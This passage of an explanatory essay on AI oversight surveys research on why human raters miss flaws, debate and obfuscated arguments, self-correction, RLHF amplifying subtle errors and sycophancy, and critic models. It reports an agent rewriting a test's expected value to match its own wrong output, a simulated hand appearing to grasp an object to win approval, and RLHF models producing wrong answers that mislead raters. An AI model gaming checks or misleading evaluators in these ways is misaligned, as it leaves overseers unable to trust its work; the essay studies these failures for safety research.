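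Saunders and colleagues also compared how well their models could generate an answer, discriminate (say whether an answer has a flaw) and critique (say what the flaw is). They trained each model on all three tasks together, so that the same knowledge of mistakes should be available for each task.

To compare generating, discriminating and critiquing on one scale, the researchers measured the quality of the answers each ability could deliver. For generating, they took the average quality of a single answer. For discriminating, the model wrote two answers and they kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. For critiquing, they kept the answer whose critique revealed the less serious flaw, as judged by people.

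Choosing between two answers by either method generally gave better results than taking a single answer, so the models could recognise some flaws they had not avoided. This supports the view that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Larger models were also better at critiquing their own summaries, even though people found those summaries harder to find flaws in.

On summaries, discriminating worked better than critiquing, and the gap did not shrink as models grew. A model could often tell that a summary was poor without naming a flaw that a person would accept. It may sometimes have relied on superficial cues, such as the writing style of a worker whose summaries were often weak. Critiquing worked better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

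A rater who is warned of an error without an explanation still has to do most of the work of checking it. For example, a rater told only that 8051 is not prime must either trust the warning or search for a factor.

### Arguments whose authors cannot find the error

Sometimes nobody can locate an error, including whoever made it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. They studied debate, in which two debaters defend opposite answers before a judge. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a large argument with a few wrong steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which steps were wrong.

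A simple illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A computer can prove that it is not prime without finding its factors, and finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it must be prime. An honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if they could reliably say which one for any X, they could use that ability to find the factors.

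A debater can build an argument with a hard-to-find error even if they don't know the truth themselves. They pick a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue for that claim, then repeat the process with others. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten claims is false, and the debater can't tell which.

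Spot checks do little to catch a single error in a long argument. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of them wrong, and a judge checks 20 at random. The judge will miss the error 90% of the time, while a sound argument will always pass. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or flawed in this way, a clean check would lower the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 47%.

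Barnes and Christiano built such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. A judge could not dismiss them for being long, because honest arguments were long too. Two honest ones had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. Barnes and Christiano admit that the RSA-2048 argument would be easy to spot by its odd structure, and they offer worked examples from physics but no measured success rate. They conclude that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find a single error, or robust enough that it fails only when it contains many errors.

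An honest author can also make an error that is hard to find. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. He did not know it contained an error, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. A rater checking a model's long derivation is in the same position as those mathematicians if it contains one slip that neither the rater nor the model can find.

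People may be unable to fully check even a correct answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can take an AI few steps but become far too long to check once someone breaks it into steps that a person can judge. For example, if the number of human-sized steps were the cube of the number of AI steps, 1,000 AI steps would become a billion human-sized ones.

### Models that judge their own work

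The strictest way to test a rater with equal knowledge is to have a model judge its own output. The writer and judge then have the same parameters, so both can draw on the same facts.

Early results on self-correction were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions, review their answers and then answer again. GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

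When the researchers used the answer key to stop self-correction as soon as an answer was correct, GPT-4's mathematics score rose to 97.5%. The models could fix some wrong answers but could not identify which ones needed fixing. These models are long out of date, and later results are more promising. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction, which were steadier when models could consult outside resources.

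A model that leaves an error alone may be unable to recognise it, or may simply not have started looking. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The errors ranged from claims like "1 + 1 = 3" to wrong steps in longer solutions. The measure of the resulting "blind spot" is

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

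If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but only 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot would be 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. None of these were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

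Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models could already correct these errors, so the failure was closer to a lapse of attention than a lack of checking ability. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Typical examples used to train the non-reasoning models contained no correction markers such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples written by reasoning models contained dozens.

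The blind spot explains much less about the errors that models make on their own. Tsui also showed models their own real mistakes as if they were someone else's, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In the other cases, a model may have been unable to find the error or have believed the false claim.

### What current models catch

Models that act as agents now check their work almost every time, with mixed success. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. The researchers replayed each run up to the agent's first complete solution, tested that solution with the official evaluator, and compared the result with the agent's own verdict.

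| | Average across agents |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.4% |
| Reported errors that were real | 92.7% |
| "No error" verdicts that were correct | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

The agents missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions, although they could run programs and see the results. A "no error" verdict was right only about half the time, partly because about 70% of first solutions were wrong, judging by the other averages. Accuracy still rose by 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last as the agents kept working.

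One weakness is that an agent often writes its own tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 runs in which agents wrote programs for engineering calculations and failed an independent evaluation. In one run, the model Kimi K3 replaced the correct expected value in a test with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. In 11 runs, the tests' numerical tolerances were too loose to catch meaningful errors. The study examined only failed runs, so it cannot show how often passing such tests is misleading.

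In mathematics, success at finding errors depends on the level of difficulty. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had models judge competition proofs that people had already graded. Smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models, though up to 25% less consistent. With better prompts, one of them, Qwen3.5-35B, performed as well as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models could already check these proofs, but did not do so reliably when given only a general instruction to judge them.

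*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that frontier models in mid-2026 still missed critical errors in more advanced proofs. It also found that the models' strengths at writing proofs and at checking them followed different patterns, so a developer cannot assume that the model that writes the best proofs is also the best at checking them.

Checking at this level also takes people a long time. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours of human work to label the steps in models' answers to recent, open-ended mathematics questions for their benchmark, *Hard2Verify*. A specialised checking model that scored 78.3 at finding errors on an older benchmark scored 37.3 on this one. A high score on easier errors is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will do on harder ones.

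Checking is most clearly easier than answering when the question is about a single fact. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score 50% of the time. When they proposed a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and hardly any of the open ones, but the model's checking was well above chance.

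Davidson and colleagues also trained smaller models on invented facts, and all of them learned to check each fact before they learned to produce it. But when further training changed a fact, the models produced the new answer and approved both the new answer and the old one. Such a model would be a poor judge of outdated claims, even ones it would no longer write.

### Mistakes that writer and judge share

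A judge who cannot factor 8051 will accept the correction as soon as they see 83 × 97, because they have no false belief to give up. But if a writer and a judge both believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, no amount of study will reveal the error to the judge, because nothing they know contradicts the claim. The error is therefore not an overlooked flaw.

One way to tell these failures apart is to hide the answer and have the judge solve the problem again. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. The models approved 71.0% of their own wrong answers when they judged them. When they solved the problems again without seeing those answers, they repeated the original error or gave a compatible one 79.0% of the time.

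Each model was also more lenient towards its own errors. Its odds of approving a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were. A model that approved 60% of other models' errors would therefore approve between 78% and 93% of its own.

Some of these failures came from poor checking. When a model's fresh answer differed from its original one, Jin and colleagues turned the disagreement into a narrow question about the image, such as which side of the body a finding is on, and had the model answer it without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong approvals and 12.1% of the correct ones, so a precise question helped the models detect some details they had missed. The models may also have repeated errors because they read images poorly rather than because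 they held a fixed belief, and larger models might do better.

Using a different model as the judge does not remove every shared mistake. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash on past stock-market prices. Models from both families were right more than 90% of the time, but they were wrong together more than twice as often as chance would predict. For example, if each were wrong on 10% of questions, chance would predict shared errors on 1%, and the actual figure would be more than 2%. Where both models were wrong, the second would probably approve the first one's error, and only an outside record of the prices could correct them both.

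## How training on ratings favours the flaws that raters miss

Flaws that raters miss can become more common when a developer trains a model on their ratings, even if the model doesn't know the flaws exist and isn't trying to fool anyone.

The model that summarises leases writes a different summary on each attempt, and some summaries leave out exceptions that appear late in the lease. Raters short of time seldom read that far, so they approve most of these summaries. Optimisation then makes the model more likely to write summaries like the ones raters approved. The algorithm has only a score for each summary and no information about what the rater read, so it reinforces the omission along with everything the summary got right. This can happen even if the model knows nothing about clause 19 that the rater doesn't, and nothing about which pages raters skip.

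### Two rounds of training

Suppose 50% of a model's outputs are sound, 30% have a plain flaw, such as the wrong tenant's name, and 20% have a subtle one, such as a missing exception. Raters approve 90% of the sound outputs, 20% of the plainly flawed ones and 85% of the subtly flawed ones. Real training is more complicated, but we can imitate its effect by keeping outputs in proportion to their approval. If a kind of output $k$ has share $p_k$ and approval rate $a_k$, its share after one round is

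$$p_k' = \frac{p_k\,a_k}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j}$$

Raters approve 68 out of 100 outputs, of which 45 are sound, 6 have plain flaws and 17 have subtle flaws. Sound outputs therefore make up 45/68, or 66%, of what the model writes next. Repeating the calculation gives the figures for the second round.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 66% | 72% |
| Plainly flawed | 30% | 9% | 2% |
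| Subtly flawed | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| All outputs that raters approve | 68% | 83% | 87% |
| False approval rate | 46% | 68% | 80% |

Training has improved the model, raising the share of sound outputs from 50% to 72%. But the false approval rate has risen from 46% to 80%, even though the raters are as careful as before. They still catch most plain flaws, but more than nine in ten of the model's flaws are now subtle.

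The number of flawed outputs that raters miss barely changes, from 23 in every 100 outputs at the start to 22 after two rounds. The number they catch falls from 27 to about 6. So training on the ratings has removed almost only the flaws that raters were already catching.

Sometimes a model cannot produce a sound output, perhaps because the problem is too hard for it. Then its outputs on that problem start out 60% plainly flawed and 40% subtly flawed, and after two rounds they are 8% plainly flawed and 92% subtly flawed. The false approval rate rises from 46% to 80%, as before, but the model becomes no more accurate.

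### When subtle flaws spread

In the example, subtle flaws became more common even though raters approved them less often than sound work. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when this happens. They were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their main result applies to any trait an output can have. Let $p$ be the share of outputs with the trait. Training multiplies each output's probability by some weight, which averages $w_1$ for outputs with the trait, $w_0$ for the others and $\bar{w}$ for all of them. The share then changes by

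$$\Delta p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(w_1 - w_0)}{\bar{w}}$$

The trait spreads whenever $w_1$ is greater than $w_0$, so outputs with the trait only need a higher average weight than the other outputs. In the example, the weight is the approval rate. Raters approve 85% of subtly flawed outputs but 63.75% of the rest, because many of the rest have plain flaws. The formula gives $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (0.85 - 0.6375)/0.68 = 0.05$, which is the rise in the share of subtly flawed outputs from 20% to 25%.

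By the end of the second round, nearly all the other outputs are sound, and raters approve 88% of them. Raters now approve outputs with subtle flaws less often than the rest, so these outputs start to decline, but slowly. The model writes more of them than it did originally until the ninth round, and they take 23 rounds to fall below 10%.

Subtly flawed outputs would not decline if raters approved them more often than sound ones. That could easily happen with the lease, because a summary is shorter and clearer without the exceptions. If raters approved 95% of subtly flawed outputs, the ratio of these to sound outputs would rise in every round. The share of sound outputs would still rise at first, from 50% to 68% after two rounds, and then fall. After 17 rounds, subtly flawed outputs would outnumber sound ones.

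RLHF does not literally keep outputs in proportion to approval. If the developer penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, the ideal result of training gives an output $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. The calculation is the same as in the example, with $e^{\beta r}$ as the weight. If the score were the logarithm of the approval rate, setting $\beta$ to 2 would give the same result as two rounds.

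Shapira and colleagues point out that stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of change, because a few very high scores come to matter more than the average. Suppose half of a model's answers are sound and all score 1. Of the flawed half, nine in ten score 0, but one in ten looks better than any sound answer and scores 3. Flawed answers score lower on average, at 0.3, and weak optimisation with $\beta = 0.5$ reduces their share from 50% to 45%. But their share rises to 52% with $\beta = 1$ and to 85% with $\beta = 2$. A developer who saw flaws becoming rarer under light training could not safely assume that more training would continue the trend.

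A developer can also produce this effect without training the model, by generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues show that this method, known as best-of-N, makes a trait more common if it is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers.

The argument is limited to flaws that already appear in the model's outputs, which optimisation then makes more common. In their formula, the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model almost never makes a particular mistake, so raters' failure to spot that mistake has little effect on training.

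Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that stops the increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. It works because a developer can recognise agreement with the user and subtract points for it, which is much harder to do for a flaw that nobody has noticed.

### What a comparison leaves out

A rater's choice between two answers doesn't record how much better the chosen one was. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of action. An action of type A is worth 1, and raters always see this. An action of type B is worth 10, but raters see this in 40% of cases and otherwise think it is worth 0.

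Type A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula would score A higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 points. Yet the raters themselves saw an average value of 4 in B and 1 in A.

An overlooked flaw works the same way as the overlooked merit in the example. Suppose raters compare a plain, sound answer with a polished one that contains a serious error. Every rater thinks the plain answer is worth 5. The polished answer seems worth 6 to raters who miss the error and −10 to those who spot it. If 40% of raters spot it, the polished answer wins 60% of the time, and training favours it. The polished answer will win most comparisons as long as fewer than half of the raters notice the error, however bad it is.

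Numerical scores would avoid this result, since the polished answer would average −0.4. But people find scoring harder than comparing, and Casper and colleagues warn that scores are less consistent between raters.

### A simulated hand that seemed to hold an object

The robotic hand that learned to move into the raters' line of sight is an early case of training on mistaken approval. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent began by moving at random, and a person occasionally compared two short clips of its behaviour.

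The agent that only appeared to be grasping the object did not have to understand what an evaluator was in order to "trick the evaluators", as OpenAI described it. Presumably some of its early movements happened to put the hand in front of the object, the evaluator preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common.

An evaluator's mistake can affect far more behaviour than the evaluator sees. In one experiment, an evaluator taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by giving about 900 bits of feedback in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. A reward function learned from that feedback scored the rest of the robot's behaviour. If it had learned a mistake, it would have repeated it throughout.

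The researchers solved the hand problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. The case is good evidence that selection can happen without intent, but because the evaluators lacked information, it does not show what happens when raters know everything they need.

### Wrong answers before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a language model's errors harder to catch for people who have the relevant material in front of them. They trained two small models, Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs. People then judged outputs that each model had produced before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

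Wen and colleagues trained the reading model, which argued for one of two answers, in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. The "task-specific" reward model learned from people's verdicts on 8,525 answers and arguments of the same kind. The "general" one learned from 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.

The researchers did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two simplest official tests, to imitate a rater who approves a program after a little checking. On average, these two tests made up about 6% of a problem's official tests.

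The raters were more careful and better paid than many crowd workers. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept 35 after a trial, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. Raters earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one, so someone who used the full three minutes and was always right would earn $60 an hour. The programming raters were ten computer science or electronic engineering students, chosen from 20 after the researchers removed people who cheated or were careless. They had ten minutes per program and earned between $1 and $9 depending on whether they were right and how confident they were.

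| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approval rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters who made more errors after RLHF | 71% | 76% | 90% |

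Raters approved more outputs after RLHF, but the models were hardly more accurate. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only from questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain why those rates rose.

On the reading task, someone who tossed a coin would approve 50% of the wrong answers. The raters did only slightly better than that before RLHF and much worse afterwards, so the arguments must have persuaded many of them to approve wrong answers.

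The raters worked at least as hard on outputs written after RLHF as on those written before it. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions. They spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and tested them with slightly more, and more varied, cases.

### How the outputs changed

The raters' written explanations suggest why they missed more errors after RLHF. Before RLHF, the reading model often revealed its errors by defending one answer and then arguing for the other, or by inventing evidence unrelated to its answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selective quotations seemed to support its choice. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with what looked like figures quoted from an economic study, and the rater cited those figures as a reason to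 agree.

A rater with the passage could in principle check any quotation against it. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or very roughly 3,750 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of that in three minutes, with no time left to read the question or the argument.

After RLHF, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so raters relied more on tests. The tests they wrote tended to be much like the ones the model had trained on. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test. RLHF also made the model less likely to write code with the obvious edge-case errors that raters often looked for first, such as reading past the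 end of a list.

These changes are close to what we would expect from selection. Training made errors rarer where raters looked and left the others in place. None of these changes requires a model to know that an answer is wrong, although Wen and colleagues sometimes describe the models as learning to mislead people.

The researchers also tried a detection method that examines a model's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write bad programs on cue, and the method recognised those programs nearly perfectly, scoring 99.3 on a scale where guessing scores 50. On the RLHF models it was not much better than guessing. Perhaps these models had no internal signal of wrongdoing, although the method could also have failed for other reasons.

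To check whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues trained the models again and rewarded only answers or programs that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and the false approval rate rose much less. On the reading task, this was partly because the training did not improve the arguments, so more raters said they were unsure, which the researchers did not count as approval. The comparison still suggests that the increases came from the imperfect rewards and not from reinforcement learning in general.

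### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique on the blog track of the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training may account for much of this result. When they ran the study's code for the reading task, scores again rose without a rise in accuracy, but their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

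The cause was in the code, which cut every story to its first 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, whether the shortened text was enough to determine the right answer, and it judged that it was not in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the answer was right.

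This is the case in the selection example where the model cannot produce a sound output. When it can't work out the answer, it can raise its score only by arguing more convincingly.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward model, making three changes. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story. They replaced Llama 2, which can process only 4,096 tokens at once, with Llama 3.1 8B, which can process 128,000. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer and the reward model received clearer instructions for judging it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

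Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and prompts with the shortened stories, and without giving the reward model the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the large improvement depended on having the full text. But accuracy no longer fell as the score rose, as it had in the original result. Either the newer model or the better prompts had removed this decline, and they did not have the computing budget to find out which. They take its disappearance as a sign that the original result was fragile.

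Their objections to the programming result are milder. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They did not rerun the experiment, and write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

Chandna and colleagues published a version of their critique with a reply from the original team, Wen and colleagues, who say that the flaws in the reward models were intentional. They still call the deception unintended because they never instructed the models to deceive, trained them to, or explicitly rewarded it. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else. They left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate people who do not have time to check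 a long article.

The reply is only partly convincing. A rater can check a little of the story in three minutes, but the reward model cannot check any of it because it is not given the story. In the earlier debate research that the team cites as a precedent, judges who could not read the full story had a tool that verified quotations. Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never mentions these design choices. This is not quite true of the reward model, because a table in the appendix lists its inputs without the story. But a reader could easily miss this, and the table does not show that the stories were cut.

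More information seems to help reward models reject wrong answers. *ContextRL* (2026) collected 30,000 wrong responses that had received confident approval and had reward models judge them with different amounts of reference material. Reward models identified more of the responses as wrong when they had more material.

The programming result is better evidence about raters who miss flaws because they check too little. The reward came from running real tests, though too few of them, rather than from a judge without the relevant material. But only ten raters took part, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

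### What better accuracy leaves open

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human raters, so nobody knows whether people would have found their retrained model's wrong answers easier or harder to catch. They argue that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can fool people in the same way, and their retrained model showed no sign of exploiting it, since its score and accuracy rose together.

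However, the false approval rate can rise even as accuracy improves. In the selection example, the share of sound outputs rose from 50% to 72%, almost exactly the improvement that Chandna and colleagues measured, while the false approval rate rose from 46% to 80%. Their retrained model still got 28% of the answers wrong. If training removed mainly the unconvincing errors, people could miss a larger share of the errors that remained. The rerun is good evidence against the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches a model to persuade instead of to be right, but it does not test whether the remaining errors become more persuasive.

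The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' feedback. They doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on paid annotators' ratings.

Research on other tasks gives some support to the idea that RLHF can increase both approval and misleading content. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating of 5 after RLHF, a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and more often misled with statements that were literally true. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured answers that agreed with a user's false belief, and that this tendency predicted whether optimisation would make a model more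 sycophantic. These results make the general mechanism more plausible, but they concern different kinds of error from the reading task, so they don't establish how large the effect was there.

### What the raters knew

The human verdicts are still useful to people who doubt the training. Raters who had three minutes and the passage on screen approved 65% to 70% of the wrong answers, whatever led the models to produce them. The rates from before RLHF, 41% to 47%, do not depend on the disputed rewards. But these results come from a single study, and Chandna and colleagues did not check them.

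They are also evidence about knowledge parity, provided the model had no more of the story than the raters did. Neither the original paper nor the critique states how much text the model received when it wrote the answers that people judged. Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens, so it cannot have processed all of an average story, which is about 5,000 tokens long. If the developers cut the stories as severely as they did in training, the model had only the opening. So the raters probably had more of the relevant text than the model in most cases, though not necessarily for the shortest stories.

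The raters didn't need specialist facts either, because the untimed readers who set the gold labels worked from the same passages. Wen and colleagues did not later show the raters the sentences that contradicted the answers they had approved. Some raters might not have been persuaded, so we can't be certain that every miss was an overlooked flaw. But when patient readers can agree on an answer from the text alone, and hurried readers of the same text accept the opposite answer, the cause is more likely a lack of time than a lack of knowledge.

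## What helps raters who already have the knowledge

Remedies for missed flaws can also test why raters miss them. If raters catch more flaws after a change that gives them no new facts, lack of knowledge was not why they had missed those flaws. More time is one such change. In Pang and colleagues' reading experiment, readers without a time limit did far better on the same passages. If a helper also supplies facts, an improvement could come from the facts or from help in using them. A remedy can fail for many reasons, so its failure does not show that the raters lacked knowledge.

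### Pointing out the flaw

The most direct remedy is to point out a possible flaw and let the rater decide whether it is real. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, critiques helped workers who already had the passages.

OpenAI later tried the same remedy on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of ChatGPT's answers. To get programs with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's code. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and could easily tell which ones had found the bug because they knew where it was.

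One example in the paper is a function that should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's version checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT's critique was that a folder with a similar name would pass this check. For instance, "/safedir-old/passwords" also starts with "/safedir". Any rater who knows what "starts with" means can see the problem from this path, so for them it is an overlooked flaw. But the critique also recommended a safer Python function, which some raters may never have heard of.

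The study as a whole also mixes reminders with new facts. Its human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took about 50 minutes per program and could run the code and consult manuals, but CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. After reading the reviews, McAleese and colleagues concluded that this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. The researchers ranked missing knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, second, and the difficulty of the bugs third. Too little checking was therefore probably the largest cause, but the study doesn't cleanly test reviewers who know as much as the model.

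The researchers also had contractors start from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious bugs | Invented bugs and quibbles |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | High | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as high as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The contractors often deleted the model's comments but seldom added their own, which explains why the team found about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that a second contractor preferred the team's review to an unassisted one more than 60% of the time, and that contractors sometimes gave wrong ratings after seeing a bug the critic had invented. The teams reported more false bugs than contractors did alone, so part of their gain may come from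 a lower threshold for objecting rather than a better ability to tell good code from bad.

Critiques can also help raters choose which outputs to recheck. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, they asked reviewers to look again. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second contractors who rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

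These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only the answers the critic flagged. If the critic had flagged a quarter of all answers, for example, reviewers would have found problems in 6% of the total, no more than with a plain recheck, but they would have reviewed only a quarter as many answers.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

An assistant can show a rater its evidence, its verdict or both. Jain and colleagues compared these choices by having people recruited through Prolific judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It checked each sentence 50 times and used the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with that answer.

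The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, average accuracy improved significantly only for raters who saw the search results with selected quotations, but not the reasoning or verdict. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, they did about as well as unassisted raters (64.0% and 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 86%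 of the time when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

The experiment does not hold knowledge constant, because the quotations could contain facts that raters did not know, even though all raters were free to search the web. But search results alone made no difference, and adding selected quotations helped, so some of the benefit may have come from directing raters to the right passage. Raters who saw a wrong verdict were less accurate than the unassisted group despite having at least as much evidence, so a lack of facts cannot explain their lower accuracy.

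Practice may have helped more than the assistant. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who now had more experience, accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Raters can't learn from practice whether a new sentence is true, so they had probably become better at searching and checking. The later group may also have contained more capable people. The quotations no longer gave these raters a significant advantage, and seeing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone.

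### Debates before judges who cannot see the text

In a debate, each of two models has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people deciding whether to accept one model's answer are in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

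Some of the best-known results in favour of debate come from experiments that hid the relevant text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used difficult questions about science fiction stories from Pang and colleagues' dataset. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one person argued for a single answer that was wrong half the time. Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued instead of people.

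Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the story and used models as debaters. They found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

Neither experiment can show whether debate helps judges who already have the facts, because the judges got their facts from the debaters. The judges' mistakes in the human debates are more informative. In 33% of them, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or just after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. Judges lost a few points for each extra round, so even with two experts competing to inform them, they had to decide how much checking was worthwhile.

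### Debates with nothing hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with and without text hidden from the judge. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying strength judged. On questions about an article that only the debaters could see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but every judge did better with the article itself than with a debate. If a rater lacks a document, supplying it seems to work better than arranging a debate about it.

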